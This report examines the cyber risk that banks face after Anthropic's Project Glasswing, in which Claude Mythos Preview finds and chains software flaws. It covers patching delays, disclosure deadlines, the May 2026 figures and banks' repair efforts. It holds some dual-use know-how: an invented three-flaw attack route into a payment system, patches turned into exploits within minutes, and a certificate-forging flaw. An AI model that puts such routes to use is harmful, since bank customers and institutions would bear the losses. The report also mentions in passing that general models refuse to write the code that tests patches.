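# Banks, regulators and the cyber risk raised by Anthropic's May 2026 Glasswing report

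## Background: how banks fix software flaws, and what Project Glasswing is

Project Glasswing is a programme in which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations the use of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing*. On 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, it reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the hard part was now fixing them. Banks and their regulators had been worrying about the model since April. Banks rely on a great deal of software, some of it decades old and much of it bought from outside, and they repair it slowly, mostly for good reasons. The worry is that repairing it this slowly is now too risky.

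### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading customer records or crashing a server. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit used to take scarce skill, which Anthropic says is why so many flaws went unnoticed for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about, so no fix exists yet. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability.

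Security staff grade vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, according to how much harm each could do and how easily an attacker could use it. The ten thousand flaws in the May update are all rated high or critical. Each grade describes a single flaw, but attackers can combine several. Mythos Preview did this in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers. It chained several vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

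Many vulnerabilities also get an entry in a public catalogue, known as a CVE, with its own identifier, so that software makers, banks and regulators know they are discussing the same flaw. A flaw has no public entry while it is still secret. Anthropic lists identifiers in its public tally of findings only after the secrecy period ends and the cataloguing authority publishes the record, according to the tally's glossary, *About this dashboard*. Until then, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but Anthropic can use it later to prove what it had found.

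### One flaw's route into a bank

One example is CVE-2026-5194, a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials a device uses to check that a website is genuine. The attacker could then set up a fake bank website that would look legitimate to a customer.

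The first steps in fixing a flaw happen outside the bank. Anthropic says its own staff or an outside security firm reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They do this partly because maintainers have received many poor AI-written bug reports. The maintainers then write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview. The patch for wolfSSL has been released.

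A patch protects nobody until people install it. A bank that has the wolfSSL library somewhere in its equipment first has to know it is there. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells organisations to track their software down to individual packages and libraries, but says a complete inventory may be impossible. If the library came inside a product the bank bought, the bank may also have to wait for that product's maker to pass the patch on.

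Next the bank decides how urgent the patch is, because the same staff have other patches to install. Examiners look at how it decides. In guidance that draws on the federal examiners' handbook, the US Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) asks whether a bank has a process for choosing which patches to install first, and another for obtaining, testing and securely installing them.

Staff then test the patch, because it can change security settings by accident or interfere with other programs. In a bad case, they have to remove it and restore the system from backups. Tandem's *Vulnerability and Patch Management*, a template policy from a compliance vendor, outlines the routine. Staff back up the data, install the patch in a test environment, check that it has not slowed the system or opened a new security hole, and perhaps try it on a wider group of machines. If the patch fails, they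 document a formal exception.

Approval and scheduling take more time. The managers responsible for payments or cash machines have to agree to an interruption, since many patches take effect only after a restart. Souppaya and Scarfone mention machines that staff may restart only during a monthly maintenance outage. Tandem's template suggests freezing changes before holidays and other periods of heavy use or thin staffing, so a patch that arrives in mid-December could easily wait until January. After installation, staff confirm that the patch has taken effect and keep checking that nobody has removed it or restored an old version from a backup.

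Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but it also leaves the bank less time to check that the patch won't break something. Souppaya and Scarfone lean towards speed, because an organisation can largely control the disruption from a patch but not the disruption from a break-in. They also point out that new patches often depend on earlier ones, so an organisation that has let routine patches pile up must install the backlog before it can deal with an emergency.

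Good figures for how long fixes take are scarce. Verdict's *Mythos changes the landscape for vulnerability management* gives an average of 20 days to test and deploy a patch, but that figure comes from a tracking website, zerodayclock.com, and covers organisations in general. Abrol's April 2026 opinion piece, *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry*, suggests that banks might take months to deploy a fix after identifying it. In May, a source familiar with banks' Mythos findings told Reuters that banks were in some cases patching within days what they might earlier have left for weeks (CNA, *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*). If that is right, a fair part of the usual delay comes from queueing and caution, and banks can shorten it when they are alarmed enough.

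### The 90-day convention

Under the software industry's long-standing convention, called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 90-day deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, and the 45 days give users, including banks, time to install the patch before the details become public.

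The arrangement made sense when few people could find such flaws. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, from May 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand lists the assumptions behind it: probably nobody else has found the flaw, anyone who does will be in no hurry, the maker has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. Anand's experience contradicted these assumptions. He reported a flaw in an online shop in April and was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With a language model's help, he also turned published patches for React, a widely used framework for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour.

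The React case is harder for a bank because the bank can start testing only when the patch comes out, which is also when attackers can start studying the patch to find the flaw it fixes. A bank that spends 20 days testing may be open to attack for nearly all of that time, even if whoever found the flaw has agreed not to publish the details.

In November 2026, two of the most prolific finders of software flaws shortened their disclosure timelines. Google's Project Zero team used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for people to install it. It has dropped the extra 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), and will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's revised policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets a deadline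 of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Until then, its 90-day deadline applies. Anthropic is also cutting the wait between a patch and the release of full technical details from 45 days to 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Project Zero wants software makers to shrink the "patch gap", its term for the time between a fix becoming available and users installing it. This is part of a wider patching gap, in which people find flaws faster than they make and install fixes, leaving known flaws open. Shorter disclosure deadlines may narrow the wider gap or simply make it more visible. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys said that an organisation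 that patches monthly now installs fixes more slowly than flaws are disclosed. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins expected overworked maintainers to burn out and give up.

### Why banks are more exposed than most

All of this applies to hospitals and airlines too. In the days after the April launch, Reuters asked specialists how banks differ, in a story carried by iTnews. TJ Marlin, chief executive of the security firm Guardrail Technologies, said banks mix new tools with decades-old software, and that undiscovered flaws in this mixture could now be found. Costin Raiu, a co-founder of the security firm TLPBLACK, cited IBM's products as an example of decades-old technology that has been updated many times. He said Mythos "would have a field day finding exploits" in certain IBM systems.

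Marlin and Raiu both run or helped found security companies, and their April statements were predictions. Anthropic's launch examples give them some support. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. Neither is banking software, but both still had flaws despite their age and heavy testing. Speed also doesn't help with old systems that their makers no longer support. Souppaya and Scarfone note that patches for these systems will never come, so the owner has to isolate the system, replace it or accept the risk.

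Banks also have to keep their services running because customers expect to pay and withdraw money at any hour, so every restart is a small outage that someone has to justify. In Japan, 北山 (2026) reported in September, in *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣､AIが暴く脆弱性と大量パッチ* (the title describes bank systems as "on the eve of a stoppage"), that published flaws had multiplied so fast since Mythos appeared that banks might realistically have to deliberately halt their own systems.

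"Many banks use the same vendors and the same solutions," said Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. Banks rely on a narrow set of programs to sign up customers, check identities and handle transactions, and Marlin thought this could multiply the damage from a single exploit. One such supplier, FIS, has begun issuing security patches monthly and is more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). Shared suppliers can also help, since one repair at the source reduces the risk for every customer, and Anthropic chose its first partners largely for that reason. But banks that run the supplier's software themselves must each still test and install the repair.

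### The April launch

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not release to the public. By 7 April it had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could use the same ability and the company did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

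Anthropic launched Glasswing with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the non-profit Linux Foundation. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Most of the named partners make software or security products that other organisations use, so the first effect of Glasswing on most banks was likely to be more patches waiting to be installed. A dispute soon arose over which banks should have the model itself. In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into its broader Cyber Verification Program.

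In April, before Anthropic published its May figures, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the British government were in talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses in key systems, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had summoned the largest American banks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic AI model*. A week before Anthropic's update, the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury said in a joint statement that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could already do more than a skilled practitioner. The main dates of 2026 are as follows.

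- 7 April: Anthropic launches Project Glasswing.
- 15 May: British authorities publish their joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises.
- 22 May: Anthropic reports the programme's first results.
- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
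- 12 June to 1 July: US export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- 7 July: European authorities issue their warnings to the financial sector.

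## The report of 22 May 2026 and what it said that concerns banks

Anthropic's update of 22 May gives separate figures for flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own software and flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Banks depend on both kinds of software, but the update mentions banks only twice, once as something an attacker could impersonate and once in describing how the model helped to stop a fraud at a bank.

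### The partners' ten thousand flaws

Anthropic reported that after a month with Mythos Preview, most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and that together they had found more than ten thousand, an average of about 200 per partner. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic gives only one partner's own bug count, that of Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. Cloudflare's staff found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla, which Anthropic lists among the outside testers, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model.

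Anthropic does not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed, but it does give signs that fixes were coming out faster. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft expected its patch counts to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A bank that buys from these companies has more patches to test, whether or not it has the model.

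### The open-source scan

Anthropic said it had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects over a few months and had found 23,019 suspected flaws. The initial severity ratings came from the model, so six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, began checking the flaws rated most severe by hand.

| Open-source scan, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
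| The model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all suspected flaws |
| People had checked | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Turned out to be high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | includes some that only the model had rated |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

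Of the 1,752 flaws that people checked, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious than the model had thought. The remaining 1,094, or 62.4%, were serious. If the same share holds for all 6,202, then 3,873 are serious, which is the basis for Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900. That estimate does not include the flaws its partners found.

The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked flaws are like the checked ones. Anthropic doesn't say how the reviewers chose which to check. If they started with the reports that looked worst, the true total is probably lower. But the estimate also leaves out nearly 17,000 flaws that the model rated medium or low, some of which may turn out to be serious.

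### Why maintainers had patched so few

The 14% figure covers only serious flaws that Anthropic had already reported. Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* compares 97 patches for flaws of any severity with the 23,000 flaws that the model had found, which comes to 0.4%. That percentage is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had yet told them about most of the 23,000. *La BCE demande à ses banques de corriger les failles* ("The ECB asks its banks to fix the flaws"), from the French technology site Clubic, compares the same 97 patches with the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 projects, which comes to 6%.

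Part of the queue was at Anthropic, which had reported 530 serious flaws and confirmed another 827 that it had not yet passed on. Maintainers therefore hadn't been told about some 60% of the serious flaws that were ready to report. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others preferred to get findings immediately, without waiting for Anthropic to check them, and it had sent out 1,129 of these.

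Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches, one of which is timing. On 22 May Glasswing was 45 days old, halfway through a 90-day disclosure window, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. They came slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes of any severity in early September, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 in November.

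Anthropic also thinks it is undercounting patches, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. It has to use Claude to look for these fixes, and the number it has missed is unknown. Of the 75 patches it knew about, 65 had public advisories and ten did not.

The remaining reason is that maintainers have too much to do. Anthropic calls this "a genuine problem" and accepts that its own reports add to it, even at what it considers a slow pace. This reason matters most for banks, because waiting longer or counting better won't solve it.

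Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw probably covers only flaws that already have a patch. The average would then leave out slower fixes until they are finished, which would explain why it is so short when the patch rate is only 14%.

Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is mainly because these companies were repairing software they controlled, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many others the customers left open, so the figure can't be read as a success rate. The same pattern probably applies to banks, which can repair the programs they wrote as fast as their staff can work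 but have to wait for others to fix the rest.

### The argument about an interim period

Anthropic also argues more broadly that each week between finding a flaw and installing its patch is riskier than it used to be, because models like Mythos Preview make it much cheaper and quicker to find flaws and build exploits. It expects many companies to have such models soon, and says that no company, itself included, has safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It thinks developers will eventually use these models to catch bugs before releasing their software. Until then, there is an interim period "while vulnerabilities are being rapidly discovered and slowly patched".

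Much of this depends on how soon attackers get comparable models. A flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers can find it themselves or use a patch to locate it. A defender finding it and privately telling the maker doesn't by itself increase the danger.

Evidence soon emerged that other companies were catching up. *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cybersecurity tasks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That is still far from criminals having such a model, but Anthropic was itself planning a wider release. It said in late May that this would come "in the coming weeks", according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

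Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget that every patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint" for an exploit, much as Himanshu Anand had found with React. So as more patches are released, a bank that is slow to install them faces more danger.

Anthropic advises developers to release fixes sooner, make updates easy to install and keep reminding customers whose software has known flaws to update. It advises the people who defend networks, including banks' security staff, to test and install patches faster. It also recommends measures that help even when a patch is late, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough activity logs. Anthropic says none of this advice is new.

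It sets no target in days, though, and doesn't explain how a bank can cut testing without causing more failures. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood': Are banks doing enough to cope with Mythos?*, Tal Kollender, chief executive of the security company Remedio, warned that a firm that patches in a hurry may have to undo the patch and remain exposed while it waits for the supplier to send a better one. The article appeared after the April launch and does not cite the May figures. In it, Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy ThoughtLinks, wanted banks to cut installation from days to minutes wherever they could automate it. His advice suits systems that a bank can easily restart or restore, while Kollender's warning applies more to the others.

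One answer is to be more selective about which flaws to patch quickly. Mesli, Bhatiya and colleagues (2026) recommended this on 4 May, before the update, in *Anthropic’s Glasswing signals a shorter cyber risk cycle for financial services*, a paper from Capco, a consultancy that sells help with patching programmes. They argue that a severity grade alone is not enough to set priorities, and that a bank should start with flaws that an attacker can reach and that affect critical services. Where it can't patch at once, it should disconnect the affected machine from the rest of the network, restrict access or monitor it more closely. On this view, a bank would need to rush only a small part of the ten thousand fixes, but it would have to know its own systems well enough to pick the right ones.

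A spokesperson for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global in May that current approaches to disclosing flaws and installing patches could become "structurally inadequate".

### The fake bank website and the stopped transfer

One of the report's two passages that mention banks is about CVE-2026-5194, a wolfSSL flaw that could have let an attacker run a fake bank website. The report gives the bank only as an example, alongside email providers. On 22 May, Anthropic was withholding its technical analysis for a few more weeks.

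Even if a bank updated every computer it owned, this flaw might still have let an attacker fool a customer whose device had the old version of wolfSSL. Anthropic doesn't say how many people bank on devices that use wolfSSL, and it doesn't report that anyone used the flaw in an attack.

The other passage describes an attempted fraud at an unnamed partner bank. Someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and Mythos Preview "helped to detect and prevent" a wire transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic says the attacker relied on deception and mentions no flaw in the bank's software, so the case has little to do with patching. This one success suggests that the model can be useful in fraud detection, but Anthropic doesn't say how many frauds it missed or how many legitimate payments it flagged.

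Some press reports went slightly further than Anthropic's account. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* says the model averted the transfer "in real time", a detail Anthropic does not give. Security Affairs wrote that the bank used Mythos to detect and block the payment. Anthropic claims only that the model helped, and does not say whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the fraud without it.

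### No figures for banks

Anthropic does not say how many flaws were found in banks' systems or break down the partners' findings by sector. It says it publishes only totals and a few examples because details could put users at risk before patches are widely installed. Earlier in May it had declined to comment on what banks were finding with Mythos Preview, according to a Reuters story in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Some large American banks were using the model by then, so some of the ten thousand flaws may be in banks' own code, but the published figures do not show whether that would be a handful or thousands.

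Even with a count, a bank could not tell how much danger it is in without knowing which of the flawed programs it runs, whether an attacker can reach them and how long it takes to install a fix. To measure the last of these, Abrol proposed in the April opinion piece that a bank's board should be able to name its ten most critical services and give, for each, the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a confirmed repair. Abrol thought a bank that needed more than a week to provide this information was already exposed.

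### How the press and commentators applied the update to banks

Many news reports gave Anthropic's figures without mentioning flaws in banks. Even PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Mythos Has Uncovered More Than 10K Vulnerabilities*, written for the payments industry, followed the figures with a survey about forged documents and deepfakes at large companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) repeated the example of the fake bank website and described patching as the bottleneck, which is a fair summary of the update.

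Clubic went furthest, reporting around 26 May that the model had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in software used by financial infrastructure. It also reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) had called in the euro area's banks to fix flaws found by Mythos. Anthropic had described the software as systemically important in general, without mentioning finance, and had counted both high and critical flaws in the 10,000. Clubic's reasoning is sensible, since banks use open-source libraries for payments, trading and risk management, and one flaw could affect dozens of banks at once. But its examples of such libraries, OpenSSL and Log4j, do not come from Anthropic's update.

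The ECB also had its own reasons for the meeting. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, told the Financial Times that attackers could now work out a flaw within 30 minutes of a patch coming out, so banks could no longer take weeks to install patches. A Greek news site relayed his remarks around 25 May (*Συναγερμός στην ΕΚΤ για το νέο μοντέλο Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, "Alarm at the ECB over the new AI model"). His concern fits Anthropic's argument about delay, but he didn't mention the May figures in those remarks.

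On 3 June, Willing wrote an article for the trade site CX Today that put the ten thousand flaws alongside comments by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. Bailey had told Bloomberg TV the week before that the Bank's head of IT expected "a ton of patching that then has to follow very quickly". Bailey's remark is better evidence than most of the commentary because it comes from an institution that has to install the patches. But he was talking about the new models in general, and the connection with Anthropic's count is Willing's.

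In early June, *Stručnjaci upozoravaju* ("Experts warn") in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list named slow patching as a key risk for banks and said they had sometimes taken several weeks to patch. The article drew on the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and cited "thousands" of previously unknown flaws, which was Anthropic's wording in April. Anthropic's 22 May report supports the general point about delay but has no data on how long banks take.

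Company executives also made the connection in opinion pieces. Askarov (2026), co-chief executive of CONCRYT, warned in *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early* that the industry would not have it so easy with Mythos. Sanii (2026) argued in *Mythos access may be limited, but banking threats are there* that banks cannot count on fixing every weakness in time and should watch their transactions for signs of an attack as it happens. Sanii runs INETCO, which sells software for detecting payment fraud, and so has an interest in that conclusion.

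Sanii doesn't cite the May figures, though Anthropic's account of overloaded maintainers would have supported the claim that some fixes will come too late. The stopped wire transfer would also have helped, since monitoring for suspicious payments might catch that kind of fraud and patching would not. Sanii instead relies on an estimate by the financial-crime firm Nasdaq Verafin that fraud cost $579.4 billion worldwide in 2025. Those losses came before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, so they show that fraud was already a large problem but not that the model has made it worse.

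## The American banks that tested the model

Anthropic's May report gives no count of flaws in banks' own systems. Ten days earlier, Reuters had published the closest thing to one, reporting that a handful of large American lenders were rushing to fix flaws Mythos Preview had found. JPMorgan Chase had been using the model since the launch. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, while most other banks were still asking for it.

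### What the banks found

In a story carried by The Star, Reuters quoted an unnamed person with knowledge of the findings as saying the model was turning up "several hundred to thousands" of flaws ranked low to moderate. Reuters doesn't make clear whether that figure is for each bank or for all of them together. These flaws are not among Anthropic's ten thousand, which are all high or critical.

Banks would normally leave such flaws for later, but they hurried because the model was good at combining several lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, as it had done in the Linux kernel. The same unnamed person said banks were taking days to repair flaws that used to wait weeks.

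Several unnamed people told Reuters that the model combined flaws, and a senior bank regulator, also unnamed, said it very quickly connected weaknesses that people might have taken much longer to link. Only one person reported the number of flaws and the faster repairs. Nobody said how many of the combinations worked, which would indicate the danger better than the number of flaws.

Pat Opet, JPMorgan's global chief information security officer, gave some support on the record in a July webcast that appears with J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The Year of the Trojan Fire Horse*. He said the new models could chain flaws together and show that a known flaw was much more severe than people had thought. He was describing the models in general and did not say what they had found at JPMorgan.

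Getting results took more than access to the model. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, another Glasswing partner, told Reuters that his team spent a whole weekend working out how to use it before they started looking for bugs.

### How three minor flaws can open a payment system

Combination is a problem for banks because they usually grade flaws one at a time and fix the worst first. Here is an invented example. A bank's staff find three flaws in its internal systems:

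- The staff directory shows the names of the automated accounts that programs use to log in to one another. This ranks low, because a name alone opens nothing.
- An old reporting tool lets anyone on the office network guess passwords as many times as they like. This also ranks low, because the guesser needs to know an account name first.
- A bug in the file-sharing software lets the reporting tool's account change files that it should only be able to read. This ranks low because only a trusted program uses that account.

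One of the files holds instructions for the payment system. An attacker who has taken over one employee's laptop can look up the account name in the directory, use the reporting tool to guess the password, and change the payment instructions. If the bank fixes critical flaws within a week and minor ones within three months, this route could stay open for three months while staff work on flaws that look worse.

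Fixing any one of the three flaws would close the route, so the repair is easy, but the combination is hard to spot. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of them are useless to an attacker, and no security team has time to check them all by hand. A model that can read the code and try out the promising combinations makes the search much easier, for the bank and for an attacker with a similar model.

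A bank could respond by grading whole attack routes, so that a minor flaw counts as critical when it forms part of a working attack on an important system. A bank without such a model can still do some of this. Mesli and colleagues advise starting with flaws that affect critical services. That would move the file-sharing bug up the list because it affects payments, and fixing that bug alone would be enough to stop the attack.

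Banks can also block attack routes that nobody has found yet. *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), published in April by JPMorganChase's technology leaders, lists ten measures, including removing permanent access rights that staff don't need and dividing networks into separate parts. In the example, a barrier between the office network and the reporting tool would stop the attacker even if all three flaws were left unrepaired.

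### More outages and older machines

Faster repair could disrupt service for customers. Two of Reuters' sources said the extra work could mean taking systems offline more often, and one added that banks would try to keep the disruption small. Neither said the work had already led to an outage.

Opet's explanation of why repair is slow makes more outages plausible. Companies have built many automated tools for finding flaws, he said, but far fewer for fixing them. An outage caused by a bad patch looks the same to a customer as one caused by an attacker, so many organisations have preferred keeping systems running to fixing them, a preference Opet thought they would have to reconsider.

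AI can write some of the fixes, but Opet said that general models may refuse to write the code that tests whether a fix works, because it can be identical to the code that exploits the flaw. Security teams can get models with fewer restrictions, but a bank's ordinary programmers use general models, which refuse to help with attacks.

Old software slows all of this. A source at a major bank told Reuters that the findings were putting banks under pressure to upgrade technology nearing the end of its support. Opet expected suppliers to fix their current versions first, and perhaps only those. Cembalest (2026), in *Patchmageddon*, adds that a company that must install old updates before a patch may also have to rework its databases. Michael Cembalest is a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management business, and Opet and other security staff at the bank contributed to the paper.

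Much of the banks' oldest code is in languages such as COBOL, which few programmers now know well. This gave the systems some accidental protection. The new models can read COBOL, so flaws that people were unlikely to notice are now easier to find.

If old equipment can't run current software, the bank has to buy new machines. JPMorgan's June estimates, which Cembalest reproduces, show that prices for server racks had risen roughly three- to fourfold since January, with a wait of six months or more. Storage had roughly tripled in price and took four to five months to arrive. A bank that decided in June to replace unsupported servers would probably be running the old ones until at least December.

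JPMorgan analysed the open-source software it uses and reported that updating all of it to the latest version would remove half of its high and critical issues. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good part of the danger comes from flaws with existing fixes that nobody has installed. Opet didn't say how many issues the updates would remove, or how much of the updating the bank had done.

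### What executives said in public

Bank executives at first treated the model as a new stage of an old problem. On JPMorgan's earnings call on 14 April, chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said the risk was "happening on a continuum" that the bank had dealt with for a long time. Two days later Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY Mellon, which also had the model, called it an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

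Observer's *Wall Street CEOs' First Reactions to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that David Solomon of Goldman Sachs called his bank "hyper-aware" of what the new models could do. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley confirmed that his bank had access and imagined that banks would collectively get better at security as a result. Neither described a particular flaw.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has said the most, and his language has grown stronger. On the April call he said AI had made cyber risk "worse" and "harder", although American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* describes him as playing down the danger then. Later that month, when an interviewer in Oslo asked for his top concerns, he immediately answered "Cyber" (Fortune, 2026). On 5 May, at an Anthropic event, he called the risk "very high" and praised the company for giving others time to study the model and prepare.

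In July, The News International's *‘A real issue’* (2026) quoted him comparing Mythos to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals" and reported that he wanted controls on access to the technology. By 6 October he was saying that AI risks "went up 10-fold after Mythos", but that he would not "get hysterical" about whether the threat was existential (Bloomberg's *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026)).

Dimon did not say what had gone up tenfold, so the number is best read as emphasis. His bank has had the model longer than almost any other bank, which makes his growing alarm worth taking seriously. But his alarm may also reflect other events between April and October, including several cases in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. In the October interview he mentioned the trouble that AI agents could cause, so his concern by then went well beyond flaws in JPMorgan's software.

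Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, sounded much calmer. On 20 April he told journalists that the model was not "causing panic" at his bank and was something to bear in mind in everyday risk management. He thought banks were prepared, and he supported limiting access for the time being, even though everyone wanted access. Sewing spoke three weeks before Reuters described the repairs. The European bankers and regulators Reuters asked knew of no bank in Europe that had the model, so he was probably judging the risk without test results of his own.

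European bankers' reactions in April were mixed. Three days before Sewing spoke, C. S. Venkatakrishnan of Barclays called Mythos a serious threat to the global banking system, according to the same April CNA story. Barnum and Vince, whose American banks had the model, sounded about as calm as Sewing. Yet in October, Realtid's *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen* (the Swedish title says the bank took in 1,000 consultants to plug the AI holes) still cited Sewing's remark as a sign that Europe was calmer than America.

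### Bank of America's thousand contractors

Bank of America has given the most detailed figures. In July its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told Bloomberg that the new models meant "a big change in the amount of work", and said the bank had more than 3,000 cybersecurity staff and spent over $1 billion a year on security (*BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026)). On 14 October he told CNBC that the bank had hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help with patching, who were still there. They were working on the bank's own programs and on software from its suppliers, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*.

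The second quarter ran from April to June, so the hiring may have begun before Anthropic published its May figures. Moynihan linked the hiring to the arrival of the new models and did not mention Anthropic's count.

He also told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter on software repairs and anti-money-laundering controls combined. The US Treasury had just fined the bank about $1.2 billion over those controls, so the spending on them may be large. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* nevertheless opens by saying that the bank spent more than $100 million fixing bugs that Mythos had found. Realtid rightly warns against treating the total as the cost of Mythos.

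Moynihan did not say how much of the $200 million went on software. If half did, the repairs cost about two-fifths of the bank's usual quarterly security budget of about $250 million.

Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* points out that he didn't say how serious the flaws were either, and the bank has not disclosed how many it found or fixed. JPMorgan has given even less detail about its effort. Dimon told Bloomberg TV only that he thought "hundreds of people" were working on it full time. These statements confirm that large banks are putting far more people into repairs, as one would expect from the Reuters story. Neither bank said how long repairs take, so the statements don't confirm that they now take days.

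Using contractors also creates a risk. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* that a bank's list of unrepaired flaws is in effect a guide to attacking it, and that Bank of America was now sharing its list with people it supervises less closely than its employees. Krell's firm sells security services, and he offered no evidence that anything had leaked. Still, a bank that hires quickly to speed up patching has less time to vet its contractors.

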